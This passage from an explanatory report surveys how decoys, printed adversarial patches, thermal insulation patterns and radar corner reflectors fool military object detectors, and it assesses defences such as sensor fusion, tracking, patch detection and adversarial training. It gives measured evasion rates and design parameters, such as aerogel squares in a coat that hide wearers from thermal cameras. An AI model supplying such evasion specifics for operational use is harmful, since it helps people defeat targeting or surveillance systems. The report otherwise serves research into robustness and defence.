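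The evidence for a more widely shared Iranian story is much weaker. On 4 March 2026 the Israeli military posted an infrared video of a strike on what it called an Mi-17 helicopter, and social media users claimed that the missile had hit a painting. NDTV's *Did Israel Bomb A Helicopter Painting?* reports this claim and says that others took the smoke's movement as a sign of a real target. Experts cited by NDTV's Hindi edition doubted that ordinary paint could produce the heat signature and shadow in the video. SeeCheck's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* found no official confirmation of a decoy, and AAP's *Old videos and AI fakes cloud Middle East conflict* identified an image of bombed aircraft stencils as synthetic.

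Russia has painted images of aircraft on its airfields, probably to mislead drone seekers. Ukrinform's *Russia applying decoy to save warplanes from Ukrainian strikes* reports that the British Ministry of Defence saw fake fighters at Kirovskoe in occupied Crimea and similar scenes at at least 12 other bases. Justin Bronk of RUSI, quoted in RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields, new satellite images show*, thought they were probably meant to draw off attack drones with "simple cameras for image recognition of aircraft shapes". The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024) goes further, saying the practice has likely prevented some attacks. The best evidence that the paintings fool drones would be a drone hitting one while real aircraft stood nearby, but there seems to be no published case. Even that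 would not show whether a trained network made the error, since a simple seeker may only compare shapes with a stored picture.

Some newer decoys seem to target trained networks. In November 2026, UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* described roadside pickup trucks carrying uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns, in imitation of the mobile crews that shoot at drones. UNN considers them a likely response to the Hornet-2, a drone that can identify targets independently, but notes that there is no reliable data on whether they work. The Pokrovsk veteran likewise calls deceiving classifiers his proposal, "not an observed result", and points out that outsiders cannot see what a military classifier decides. His own experience was with fooling people. In January 2025 he faked a radio call from a trench, and Russian soldiers who had intercepted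 it came out to check, so the Ukrainians learned who held the position.

Public accounts of these wars therefore contain good evidence that decoys fooled people. They also suggest a plausible purpose for decoys aimed at seekers, but they document no case of a decoy fooling a trained classifier. A detector trained on pictures of launchers would probably give a high score to a wooden launcher that looks right to an analyst, but nobody has published such a result.

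### Patterns that a detector reports as objects

Researchers have measured false detections using printed patterns instead of dummy vehicles. *DPatch* (2018) introduced a small pattern that, when pasted into an image, could make a detector report the pattern as an object of a chosen class and ignore everything else. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) described a "Creation Attack" that uses inconspicuous stickers to make a detector detect a stop sign where there is none.

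Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), from the US research organisation MITRE, took such patterns outdoors in *APRICOT*. They computed 60 patches, each meant to make one of three public detectors report one of ten everyday objects, such as a person, a suitcase or a clock. The calculation averages over random views, as for a hiding patch, but it adjusts the patch to increase the detector's confidence in the chosen class.

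Twenty volunteers used their phones to take 1,011 pictures of the printed patches in public places. Braunegg and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the detector drew a box that overlapped the patch, was no more than twice its size and had a score above 0.3. The table combines results for patches computed on all three models, so it includes attacks on detectors other than the one used to compute the patch.

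| Result | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any object, patch pasted into an image | 77 percent | 65 percent | 76 percent |
| Any object, patch printed and photographed | 38 percent | 17 percent | 31 percent |
| Chosen object, patch pasted into an image | 24 percent | 9 percent | 27 percent |
| Chosen object, patch printed and photographed | 11 percent | 2 percent | 4 percent |

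The patches seem to have lost at least half their effect when printed, but the printed ones were also smaller in the picture. The pasted patches took up 5 to 25 percent of it, and the photographed ones usually about 2 percent. Larger patches worked better, so the difference in size probably explains some of the loss. The rates for "any object" probably also overstate the pattern's effect. Detectors often called square patches kites and round ones doughnuts, which suggests that the outline of the card contributed, and a plain card might have caused some of the same errors.

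For an army, how often an attack produces any false object may still matter more than how often it produces a chosen one. Braunegg and colleagues used detectors trained on a public collection of everyday objects, such as kites, and falsely detecting a kite is harmless. A military detector may have only a few classes, most of them targets, so the deceiver may not care which one it reports.

Resolution is a greater obstacle. A patch that fills 2 percent of a 12-megapixel photograph is about 490 pixels across. Even if the software shrank the photograph to a fifth of its width, the patch would still span nearly 100 pixels. To span that many pixels in an image from a drone with a ground sample distance of 5.6 centimetres, a patch would have to be about 5.5 metres wide.

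A false target has an advantage over a hiding pattern because it does not need to work all the time. At 30 frames per second, a pattern that succeeds in 17 percent of frames causes about five false detections a second, which may be enough for a tracker to report an object. A hiding pattern with the same success rate leaves the truck visible in about 25 of the 30 frames. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly suggests that, for physical sensors in general, a false positive may be easier to produce than perfect suppression. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) lists numerous spurious detections among the effects of its patch in radar images.

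A plywood howitzer can deceive both the software and a human reviewer, but an analyst who checks an alarm triggered by a computed pattern will see a colourful sheet on the ground. Computed patterns therefore seem better suited to wasting reviewers' time or misleading an unsupervised drone.

### Mistaking civilians for targets

An attacker can also try to make a weapon look harmless. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested this on a shore camera that looks for uncrewed boats carrying explosives. In tests on image files, patches on the hull hid the boat in up to 29 percent of attempts, but none of the 420 configurations made the detector label a hostile boat as a fishing, sailing or pleasure boat. Reifschneider expects ordinary disguise to succeed where the patches failed, though he did not measure this. There is a precedent in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces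 have used fishing boats in confirmed attacks and put dummies on board to make boats look crewed.

Every such attack gives the defender a reason to suspect real fishing boats. Reifschneider proposes comparing how a boat moves with the type of boat the camera reports. A supposed pleasure boat that heads straight for the port at 15 to 20 knots triggers an alarm in 94 to 95 percent of cases. But the full set of motion checks also flags 4.9 percent of all innocent traffic and 12.3 percent of innocent recreational traffic. If 1,000 innocent pleasure boats and one hostile boat approach, and the checks catch the hostile one, only one alarm in 124 is real. An alarm with those odds might justify sending a patrol boat to look, but it would not justify opening fire.

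Decoys make such errors more dangerous on land as well. If the area with the 10 launchers and 100 decoys also contains 1,000 civilian trucks, and the detector mistakes 2 percent of the trucks for launchers, the list grows to 89 alarms, 20 of which are civilian trucks. A reviewer with time for each picture might wrongly approve one in 20 of those trucks, leaving one on the list. A reviewer hurrying through the decoys might approve one in four, leaving five. These rates are invented, but decoys are meant partly to put reviewers under pressure, and that pressure adds to the risk for civilians.

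A decoy that looks military can still endanger civilians. The mannequins stand along roads in occupied territory, and a drone that strikes an empty pickup there may hit people driving past. The laws of war permit decoys as ruses but prohibit pretending to be a civilian in order to kill or capture an enemy. One reason for this prohibition is that soldiers who have been attacked from fishing boats may start shooting at civilians in similar boats.

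### Heat, shadows and a second look

Most decoys copy the appearance of a weapon and little else. Business Insider noticed that the jet painted at Mozdok air base in southern Russia was ghostly white and cast no shadow, unlike a real aircraft in the same satellite picture. It was also missing from a picture taken on 21 June 2023, more than six months earlier. At Kirovskoe, helicopters regularly landed on the painted fighters. The British Ministry of Defence said that this completely undermined the deception and revealed how many aircraft were actually there. Planners with dated pictures can use these clues, but a drone on its final approach has no such pictures, so it benefits only if somebody has already removed the paintings from its target list.

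Supporting equipment is harder to fake than a single vehicle. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes a Russian crew hunting a Patriot air defence system. A surveillance satellite picks up electronic signals and guides a drone to the area, where the crew looks for a launcher, a generator and finally the radar. A wooden launcher on its own would lack the signals, generator, radar and engine heat.

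El Español, citing an investigation by The Telegraph, reports that the Chinese company Gauss sells Russia inflatable tanks, air defence systems and aircraft, including some aircraft for a few hundred dollars. According to the company's sales material, certain models imitate the heat and radio emissions of the originals, and special shelters give off heat as if equipment were parked inside. No independent test seems to support these claims, and the Pokrovsk veteran warns that decoys with heat and radio emitters are not cheap. TechRadar's *De faux avions militaires à quelques centaines de dollars* says the total value of Russia's imports is hard to establish, though Russian media put the country's spending on decoys at nearly $600,000 in 2021, before the full-scale invasion.

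Further checks remove decoys quickly if they provide new information. If each check passes 90 percent of the real launchers and 30 percent of the decoys, the first leaves about 8 of the 9 launchers and 18 of the 60 decoys that the detector flagged, so 31 percent of the remaining alarms are real. A second check raises that share to 57 percent, and a third raises it to 80 percent. By then, however, the defender has missed more than a third of the 10 real launchers, and each check has taken time.

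The calculation also assumes that the checks make independent errors. An inflatable launcher will look much the same on a second pass with the same camera an hour later. It may look different in thermal or radar images, or on a pass a week later if it has not moved and there are no tracks around it.

Once analysts have confirmed a decoy, they can also add it to the training data. The veteran expects a new type of decoy to work only briefly before the opponent's models learn to recognise it, though he admits nobody knows how long that will take. Robert Tollast of RUSI, quoted by El Español, notes that replicas are far easier to make than the equipment they imitate. A manufacturer can therefore respond to retraining with a new design, as with new paint schemes.

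## Thermal cameras, radar and combined sensors

An inflatable launcher, a patch or a coat of paint that fools an ordinary camera may not fool a sensor that doesn't depend on reflected light. A thermal camera records heat radiation, and an imaging radar records the echoes of its own pulses, so an opponent has to change different properties of the target to mislead each one. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) notes that hot and cold materials cannot directly reproduce the textures that visible-light attacks depend on.

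### Heat, emissivity and insulation

The thermal cameras in most of these experiments pick up wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres and give each pixel a single grey value. That value depends on the temperature of the surface and on its emissivity, the heat it radiates as a share of what a perfect radiator at the same temperature would give off. Cloth and most paints have an emissivity close to 1, and aluminium foil has one close to 0. A surface with low emissivity also reflects heat from its surroundings. The temperature it appears to have on camera, *T*app, follows from

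*T*app⁴ = *ε* × *T*⁴ + (1 − *ε*) × *T*env⁴

where *ε* is the emissivity, *T* the surface temperature and *T*env the temperature of the surroundings, all temperatures in kelvin. When the two temperatures are close, lowering the emissivity by Δ*ε* lowers the apparent temperature by roughly

Δ*T* ≈ Δ*ε* × (*T* − *T*env)

On a coat at 32 degrees Celsius in surroundings at 22 degrees, a strip with an emissivity 0.32 lower than the cloth's looks about 3 degrees colder than the cloth beside it. If the surroundings are also at 32 degrees, the strip does not show up in the thermal image.

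Insulation, by contrast, keeps body heat from reaching the outer surface. An attacker can also heat parts of the target with small bulbs or electric films. In *AdvDyn*, a study from China's National University of Defense Technology, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that heat from such elements spreads and blurs the edges of the pattern, and that the elements soon drain their batteries. The main outdoor tests of 2026 used foil or insulation instead.

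### Clothing and patches tested outdoors

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, fixed 36 six-centimetre squares of aerogel, a light insulating material, inside a sun-protection coat. A program chose their positions by covering a 3D model of a person with real thermal photographs and moving the squares until YOLOv9's detection score fell from every side. The squares show up black on a thermal camera, while the coat looks ordinary to the eye.

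Eight volunteers turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from the camera. Outdoors, the detector missed them in 77 percent of images when the squares on the coat were in the computed positions, 23 percent when the positions were random, and 8 percent when the coat had no squares. Computing the positions therefore added 54 percentage points over random placement. This is a much clearer result than for roof patches in visible light, where random sheets produced much of the effect. More insulation did not help. In simulation, 60 squares hid the wearer slightly less often than 36. Zhu and colleagues had earlier found that fully insulated clothing worked poorly, perhaps because an evenly dark figure still has the outline of a person.

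The coat worked almost as well in fog as in sunshine, but crossed arms covered part of the pattern and cut its success from 81 to 61 percent. Above about 30 degrees, the squares become nearly as warm as the body and the pattern fades. The scoring also favoured the attacker, because a detection counted only if the detector gave the person a score of at least 0.7. The coat was less effective against detectors that the program had not used, hiding its wearer from YOLOv8 in 50 percent of images and from DINO, a detector of a different design, in 19 percent. A second coat, whose pattern was computed using three detectors at once, raised these rates to 68 and 57 percent.

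Chen and colleagues attached foil and insulating tape to people's upper bodies in a computed pattern of black and grey blocks. They set the detection threshold at 0.3, which makes hiding harder, and their detector, YOLOv5, found 98.7 percent of people without a patch. Indoors, at 2 to 8 metres, the patch hid the wearer in 94 percent of frames. Outdoors, the result depended on the background, so they computed separate patterns for fields and cities. They also built a panel of 24 cells in which a small voltage changes the emissivity, so a wearer could switch patterns on the move. The table shows how often, in percent, the detector missed the person.

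| Pattern | In a field | In a city |
|---|---|---|
| General pattern, foil and tape | 82 | 53 |
| Field pattern, foil and tape | 91 | 31 |
| City pattern, foil and tape | 69 | 80 |
| Field pattern, switchable panel | 82 | 42 |
| City pattern, switchable panel | 69 | 56 |

Chen and colleagues' figures support the claim that a pattern made for the background beats one made for a different background, which is narrower than their conclusion that dynamic patches significantly outperform static ones. A wearer who always switched the panel to the right pattern would reach 82 percent in the field and 56 percent in the city, hardly better than the general pattern in foil and tape, which needs no power. The panel's coarser grid, 24 cells instead of 48, may explain part of the shortfall. The outdoor results also include no plain patch of the same size for comparison. A random patch added to image files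 hid people in only 5 percent of cases, but the rate may differ for foil in a street.

Both groups tested at very short range. Zhu and colleagues found that success fell quickly beyond 8 metres, and Chen and colleagues show sample pictures from their tests beyond 15 metres. These short distances are less restrictive for a vehicle, because a pattern on a truck can be larger. With the same lens, an 8-metre truck at 37 metres is as long in the picture as a 1.75-metre person is tall at 8 metres. Thirty-seven metres is still low for a reconnaissance drone, but a drone attacking the truck would come that close in its last seconds of flight.

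A patch on a truck's cab roof leaves the engine, exhaust and hot tyres uncovered. The evidence on vehicles is limited. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) reports that a patch hid a vehicle in 696 of 750 video frames, or 93 percent. But the vehicle was probably a model without a running engine, because *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024) says that earlier published physical infrared attacks targeted pedestrians or model cars. The TNO overlay also worked on infrared video, but van Lier and colleagues added it to the image data, not to a vehicle.

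### Reflectors in radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes pictures with microwaves. An aircraft or satellite sends pulses to one side as it flies, records the echoes at many points along its path, and combines them as if one very long antenna had received them. A longer antenna can distinguish objects that are closer together, so SAR can produce detailed images from far away, even at night and through cloud or smoke. SAR is no longer limited to a few governments. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, count 48 SAR satellites operated by one company, ICEYE, and 7 by another, Capella Space, in June 2025.

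Smooth ground deflects the pulses away from the radar and looks dark. Metal objects with many right angles send much of the pulse back and look bright. An opponent can exploit this with a corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles to each other. A pulse that bounces off all three returns in the direction it came from. Engineers measure the strength of an echo by its radar cross section *σ*, the area of an idealised object that would return the same echo. For square plates of width *a* and a radar of wavelength *λ*, the maximum is

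*σ* = 12π*a*⁴ / *λ*²

At a wavelength of 2.5 centimetres, a reflector with plates one foot (30 centimetres) wide has a radar cross-section of roughly 500 square metres, the figure Zhang and colleagues cite for this size. Doubling the width makes the echo 16 times stronger. A cheap reflector that one person can carry may therefore return a stronger echo than the vehicle beside it, whereas a printed patch has to be larger to remain visible from farther away.

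Zhang and colleagues tested this idea entirely on a computer. They used radar images of ten types of military vehicle from MSTAR, a public American collection from the 1990s, with the vehicles placed in larger radar scenes. They trained a RetinaNet detector to locate each vehicle and identify its type, then added the simulated echo of a one-foot reflector to the images.

| Reflectors | Mean average precision (0 to 100) |
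|---|---|
| None | 57 |
| On the centre of each vehicle | 32 |
| At random places in the scene | 57 |
| On the centre of each vehicle, after retraining | 56 |

As a control, reflectors were also placed at random, and bright spots elsewhere in the scene did not disturb the detector. Zhang and colleagues also tried every possible position for three reflectors on a few images and found that they disrupted the detector most when close together near one vehicle. They nevertheless call reflectors a poor tactical choice because the defender can retrain the model, and because older software can easily find very bright spots, which may prompt someone to send a drone with an ordinary camera.

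The simulation does not fully support this judgement. The score also penalises a wrong vehicle type, so part of the drop from 57 to 32 may come from vehicles that the detector found but misclassified. The retrained model was tested only on reflectors in the same central position as in its training data, whereas an opponent would move them. The simulation also used a shorter radar wavelength than the radar that took the MSTAR images, which would make the reflectors somewhat too bright.

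Later researchers looked for arrangements of reflectors that mislead a model more reliably. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) restricted the changes in the image to bright points that follow a physical model of radar echoes. However, the method can place these points in the target's radar shadow. Lemeire and colleagues point out that no pulse reaches that area, so a real reflector there would return nothing. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) instead simulates a few reflecting objects that an opponent could put on the ground near the target. In *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024), three added points misled models unfamiliar to the attacker in 35 percent of cases on average, up from 26 percent with the earlier method.

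Earlier physical methods assumed that the attacker knew the radar's direction and could aim the reflectors at it. Lemeire and colleagues removed this assumption. Each of their reflectors returns a strong echo over about 90 degrees, so four facing in different directions cover the full circle. Their program simulates every reflection path within each reflector, turns the echoes into a radar image, and adjusts the reflectors' positions and tilts to increase the classifier's error averaged over many directions. Four reflectors succeeded in 69 percent of cases against a classifier that the attacker knew fully.

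An attack counted as successful here if the classifier gave the target any wrong label. Eight of the ten MSTAR classes are armoured or armed vehicles, and the other two are a bulldozer and a truck. Mistaking a T-72 tank for a T-62 therefore counts as a success, but that mistake would hardly protect the tank from attack. The classifier also received images already centred on the target, so the experiment did not test whether a detector searching a whole landscape would miss it.

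Lemeire and colleagues and the RAND team disagree about how much it matters that reflectors are conspicuous. Lemeire's team argues that radar images are so hard for people to read that the attacker has little need for subtlety. This is true of an image of a single vehicle, but a non-expert could spot a cluster of very bright points in an empty field. Reflectors would attract less attention in a village or a rail yard, where there is plenty of metal.

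No published study has tested these attacks with a real radar in flight, according to Lemeire and colleagues. Their simulation approximates the effect by adding the reflectors' echoes to an existing image, which leaves out pulses that bounce between a reflector and the vehicle. A field trial would be fairly easy to arrange because reflectors are cheap and companies sell satellite radar images.

### Intercepted speech

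Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison between computed and simple attacks on intercepted speech. Their software identified the speaker of Mandarin recordings with an average accuracy of 82 percent. Faint noise computed to mislead a neural network lowered this to 70 percent. Two simple attacks that require no knowledge of the model lowered it further. Ordinary static reduced accuracy to 56 percent, and cutting the sampling rate (the number of measurements per second in a recording) by 10 percent reduced it to 32 percent, although human listeners did not notice the change in sampling rate. The comparison is slightly unfair to the computed attack, because Zhang and colleagues built it to defeat a transcription program but tested it on a speaker-identification program. However, the computed noise also stopped working when they played it into a microphone and sent it by radio.

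### Voting and keeping a track

Since each sensor responds to different physical properties, a defender can combine several, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. The simplest method is a majority vote, in which a system with three sensors reports a target if at least two detect it. Alternatively, the system can report a target if any one sensor detects it.

Suppose a camera, a thermal camera and a radar each miss 20 percent of trucks and raise a false alarm at 5 percent of empty places, and their errors are independent. An opponent may completely defeat one or two of these sensors.

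| Rule | Missed, no attack | Missed, one sensor defeated | Missed, two defeated | False alarms, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three | 10 percent | 36 percent | 100 percent | 0.7 percent |
| Any one of three | 0.8 percent | 4 percent | 20 percent | 14 percent |

The majority vote keeps false alarms low but fails once an attacker defeats two sensors. The looser rule is much harder to evade, but it raises 20 times as many false alarms, and a decoy that fools any one sensor is enough to trigger it.

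Both rules lose much of their value if the sensors tend to fail together. Suppose something, such as a shed with a metal roof, hides the truck from all three sensors in 10 of every 100 looks, while each sensor's total miss rate remains 20 percent. The majority vote then misses 13 percent of trucks instead of 10, and the looser rule misses 10 percent instead of 0.8. Armies have long used nets that reduce a vehicle's visible, thermal and radar signatures at the same time, and these need no computed pattern.

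Zhang and colleagues prefer a system that keeps a record of every object it has detected. When a sensor reports something, the software tries to match it to a recorded object, even if the sensor now labels it differently, and updates its estimate of that object. Because the estimate draws on many reports, a disguise has to work repeatedly.

In a simple version, the software starts with odds of 1 to 100 that a given spot on a road holds a truck. A disguised truck triggers a detection in 30 percent of looks and an empty spot in 5 percent. Each detection multiplies the odds by 0.30/0.05 = 6, and each look without one multiplies them by 0.70/0.95 = 0.74. After 10 looks with 3 detections, the probability of a truck is about 20 percent. After 20 looks with 6 detections, it is 87 percent, although the disguise has worked in 14 of the 20. The calculation requires the looks to be reasonably independent.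 Successive video frames from the same angle are not, but looks from different directions or by different sensors are closer to independent.

### The Uber crash of 2018

Zhang and colleagues use a road accident as their example of several sensors failing together. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Federal investigators said the road was adequately lit, but the camera did not detect her until two seconds before the impact.

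The software had detected an object earlier. In the last 5.6 seconds it changed its label for her at least six times, switching among classes such as vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each time, it treated her as a new object and deleted the record of her movement. It also treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. It therefore never had enough history to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

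Zhang and colleagues conclude that a majority vote among sensors can fail because a case that confuses one sensor can confuse another. By their count, two of the three sensors failed to detect her correctly. The accident supports this point, but it is better evidence for their other recommendation, because the sensors had registered something in the road for several seconds and the software discarded the object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. Uber later changed the program to keep those positions, and the investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the collision.

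Nobody was trying to deceive the car, but an opponent could exploit the same fault. In software built like Uber's, a pattern would only need to make the label flicker between "truck" and "building" to erase a track. The patches on RAND's Jeep, which split one detection into two, might have had a similar effect.

### Patches for two cameras

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues wrote that adversarial attacks were limited to one kind of sensor and that combined sensors would probably defeat them. They are still right that a printed sheet does not fool radar, but newer work has made their claim outdated for visible and infrared cameras used together.

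*Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) uses a patch that misleads both visible-light and infrared detectors through its outline rather than its colouring, because a piece of heat-blocking material has the same shape on both cameras. The physical vehicle test covered only 1 to 5 metres, and *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* appears to include this patch among the attacks on pedestrians and model cars. Long, Jiang and colleagues add in *CDUPatch* (2025) that researchers usually compute such shapes from a single pair of images, so the shape may fail on a different vehicle or in a different place.

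Long and colleagues, several of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, used colour instead. Dark colours absorb more sunlight than light ones, so a coloured board in the sun also forms a pattern of warm and cool areas. They printed boards in many colours, photographed them with both kinds of camera, and trained a small network to predict the infrared brightness of each colour. A second program then adjusted the colours of one patch to lower the detection score in both images. They printed the result on a foam board 1.2 metres square, placed it on car roofs and filmed it from commercial drones with both cameras. They report that the attack transferred well across distances, angles and scenes.

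Their explanation relies on a formula for the temperature of a surface in the sun:

*T* = (*αG* / (*εσ*) + *T*air⁴)^(1/4)

Here *α* is the share of sunlight that the colour absorbs, *G* the power of the sunlight per square metre, *ε* the emissivity, *T*air the air temperature in kelvin, and *σ* the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, not the radar cross section. With 800 watts of sunlight per square metre, air at 20 degrees Celsius and an emissivity of 0.95, the formula gives 106 degrees for a black surface (*α* = 0.9) and 46 for a white one (*α* = 0.2). Real boards stay much cooler because air carries heat away, which the formula ignores, and wind would weaken the pattern further.

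At night *G* is zero, so the formula gives every colour the temperature of the air. Long and colleagues argue that the pattern remains visible because there is sunlight in both sunny and cloudy weather, but armies rely on thermal cameras most after dark. A foam board holds little heat and would lose its thermal pattern soon after sunset. The patch might therefore deceive both cameras during the day but fail at night, when the ordinary camera is of little use and the thermal camera is the only one left to deceive. Foil also works at night, as long as the vehicle is warmer or colder than its surroundings. *MEC-Patch* (2026) likewise uses the emissivity of materials to make a patch for both cameras.

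An attacker can also target the step that combines the visible and infrared images. Many fusion networks merge features from matching positions, which relies on an object such as a truck appearing at the same place in both images. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) pairs a visible pattern on the object with an infrared pattern shifted to one side, so the infrared evidence no longer lines up with the visible object. A system that runs a separate detector on each image and combines the results by vote would not share this weakness, since neither detector needs the images to match pixel by pixel. A network that merges the images early may therefore be easier to disrupt on purpose, even if it is more accurate in ordinary use.

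### Which platforms can combine sensors

Fusion should help most in large surveillance systems. A platform such as Maven merges many kinds of data, so a truck with a painted roof may still appear in a radar image or be detected when it transmits. There seems to be no published field test of a patch that defeats an ordinary camera, a thermal camera and a radar together. But surveillance systems that use fusion have to match observations made at different times. If a radar satellite passes an hour after the drone, a truck driving at 50 kilometres per hour could be anywhere within 50 kilometres of its earlier position, and the software may be unable to tell whether both sensors detected the same truck. Fusion is therefore more reliable for parked aircraft, launchers and depots than for traffic.

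Medium-sized drones can carry both a visible and a thermal camera, as those used by Long and colleagues did. This pair protects against paint and printed patches designed for one camera, at least while both cameras can see. It protects much less against a patch made for both. The two cameras also usually look from the same position at the same moment, so a tree or a net can block both.

The smallest attack drones benefit least from combined sensors. A drone that costs a few hundred dollars may carry only one camera, because a thermal camera raises the price and an imaging radar would add far more cost and weight. Its guidance software depends on that camera for the last few hundred metres, even if other sensors helped find the target. Another aircraft could send it corrections, but jamming cuts the radio link, which is partly why Ukrainian makers put recognition software on board.

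## Defences inside the perception system

The smallest attack drones cannot combine sensors, so they have to rely on software defences. Larger surveillance systems can use the same defences alongside sensor fusion. Every defence reduces accuracy or requires extra computing time or labour, and an attacker who knows which defence is in use can adapt the pattern to it.

### Detecting the patch

A colourful pattern on a roof may be easier to find than the truck beneath it. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, tested this idea at In-Q-Tel, a fund that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. He pasted ten patches from earlier research into satellite images and trained a detector to find the patches themselves. It reached an F1 score of 0.999. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines correct detections (*TP*), false positives (*FP*) and false negatives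 (*FN*):

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

Van Etten concluded in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* that if adversarial patches are easy to find, it matters little whether they confuse an aircraft detector.

Van Etten then generated 24 new patches to hide buses, cars, trucks and vans in VisDrone, a public collection of drone pictures taken from many heights and angles. His vehicle detector had an average F1 of 0.55 without patches and 0.38 with them. A patch detector trained on ten of the 24 designs had an average F1 of 0.68 across all 24. By this measure, the patches were 24 percent more detectable than the bare vehicles (0.68 / 0.55 = 1.24), and Van Etten asks whether they count as camouflage. By his figures, 20 of the 24 do not, because the patch detector found them at least as well as the vehicle detector found bare vehicles.

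The patch detector mostly missed two black-and-white patches, with F1 scores of only 0.13 and 0.12, while those patches lowered the vehicle detection score to 0.25 and 0.38. Van Etten suspects the patch detector missed them because it had learned mostly from coloured patterns. Colour can't be the whole explanation, since the detector found several other grey patches well. Whatever the cause, an attacker can respond with a pattern unlike those in the patch detector's training set.

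All of these patches existed only in image files, and the images contained many patched vehicles. On a real road, few vehicles would have one. If 10 vehicles in 10,000 carry a patch, and a patch detector finds 9 of them but also flags 1 percent of the others, only about one alarm in 12 is real. An opponent could cause more false alarms by laying patches on sheds and empty ground. A patch detector may also miss stripes that cover a whole truck.

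Some defences erase the patch before the image reaches the object detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences, most of which work this way, on ordinary photographs of people. Without a defence, patches reduced average precision to 31 out of 100. The three best defences raised it to about 76. One of these three, PAD, takes about 30 seconds per image, so one second of video at 30 frames per second would take 15 minutes. In trials with printed patches, PAD also misidentified people as patches and erased them, an error that would hide a military target even if the opponent did nothing.

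Erasing the pattern still leaves part of the vehicle covered. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) shows an aerial test image of two patched cars in which PAD found only one of the patches. The object detector missed both cars, including the one whose patch PAD had erased.

Many of the defences that Zheng and colleagues tested failed against attackers who knew how the defence worked. PAD held up better, partly because its complexity makes it hard for an attacker to work backwards from the detector's score to a more effective patch. The defences also had difficulty finding and erasing patches that look like ordinary pictures, but those patches hid people poorly. With no defence, the detectors scored 71 and 73 against two such attacks, compared with 34 to 44 against three conspicuous ones.

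### Training on attacked images

Instead of removing the patch, engineers can train the detector to find vehicles despite it. In adversarial training, a program computes the most harmful patch *P* for the current model, adds it to the training pictures with the correct labels, and adjusts the model's internal numbers *θ* to reduce the error. It then computes a new patch for the adjusted model, and so on:

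min over *θ* of E[max over *P* of error(*θ*, *P*)]

Each training round includes a full attack calculation, and the finished model often does worse on ordinary images. The method also needs many labelled images. Wang and colleagues tried it with fewer than 1,000 and found it so unstable that they left the results out of their comparison.

The paper's own method, ARMOR, replaces the computed patches with random ones, which take almost no computation to make. In some training images, it also blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes so that the model learns from the car rather than the road around it. The researchers tested it on YOLOv3 with aerial images of a side street, using 780 for training and 63 for testing. The table gives the average confidence score for real cars. A typical detection threshold is 0.50.

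| Training | No patch | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pictures of this street | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary training on the street | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| With random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| With random patches and black backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Full ARMOR method | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Black backgrounds produced most of the gain against an informed attacker, but they made the model mistake many other things for cars, perhaps because it had learned that anything not black is a car. The full method adds a last stage that mixes the original pictures back in, which removed most of these false positives.

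The protection also worked against printed patches on real car roofs. ARMOR's average score was 0.75, compared with 0.38 for ordinary training and 0.01 for the model with no pictures of the street. ARMOR scored 0.71 against an informed attacker in footage of a car park filmed from a moving drone.

These averages include some failures. The score of 0.62 has a standard deviation of 0.20, so if the scores follow a bell curve, about 27 percent of the cars fall below the threshold. When Wang and colleagues varied the attack, the strongest version lowered the average to 0.48. The main test also favoured the defence, because the training and test pictures came from the same camera above the same street. An army rarely has hundreds of labelled pictures of a road before it starts looking for trucks there.

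ARMOR also handled motion blur worse than ordinary training did, averaging 0.65 against 0.95 on moving toy-sized cars without patches. Wang and colleagues suspect that the method makes the model depend more on the car's own features, which blur changes. A drone using ARMOR to search for fast trucks could therefore be better protected against patches but miss some trucks it would otherwise detect.

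### Proving that a patch cannot change the answer

A defence that stops today's patches may fail against a better one. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that, for certain pictures, no patch below a given size can change the system's output, whatever the patch's pattern. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) provides this guarantee for classifiers by covering parts of the picture with masks.

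*PatchCURE* (2023) explains the masks using a one-dimensional picture. Suppose a picture of a truck is a strip of nine parts, and a patch can cover any two neighbouring parts. Four masks, each three parts wide, are enough to guarantee that at least one hides the whole patch. Here, the patch covers parts 4 and 5 and makes the classifier answer "bush".

| Mask covers | Patch still visible | Answer |
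|---|---|---|
| Parts 1–3 | All of it | Bush |
| Parts 3–5 | None | Truck |
| Parts 5–7 | Part 4 | Bush |
| Parts 7–9 | All of it | Bush |

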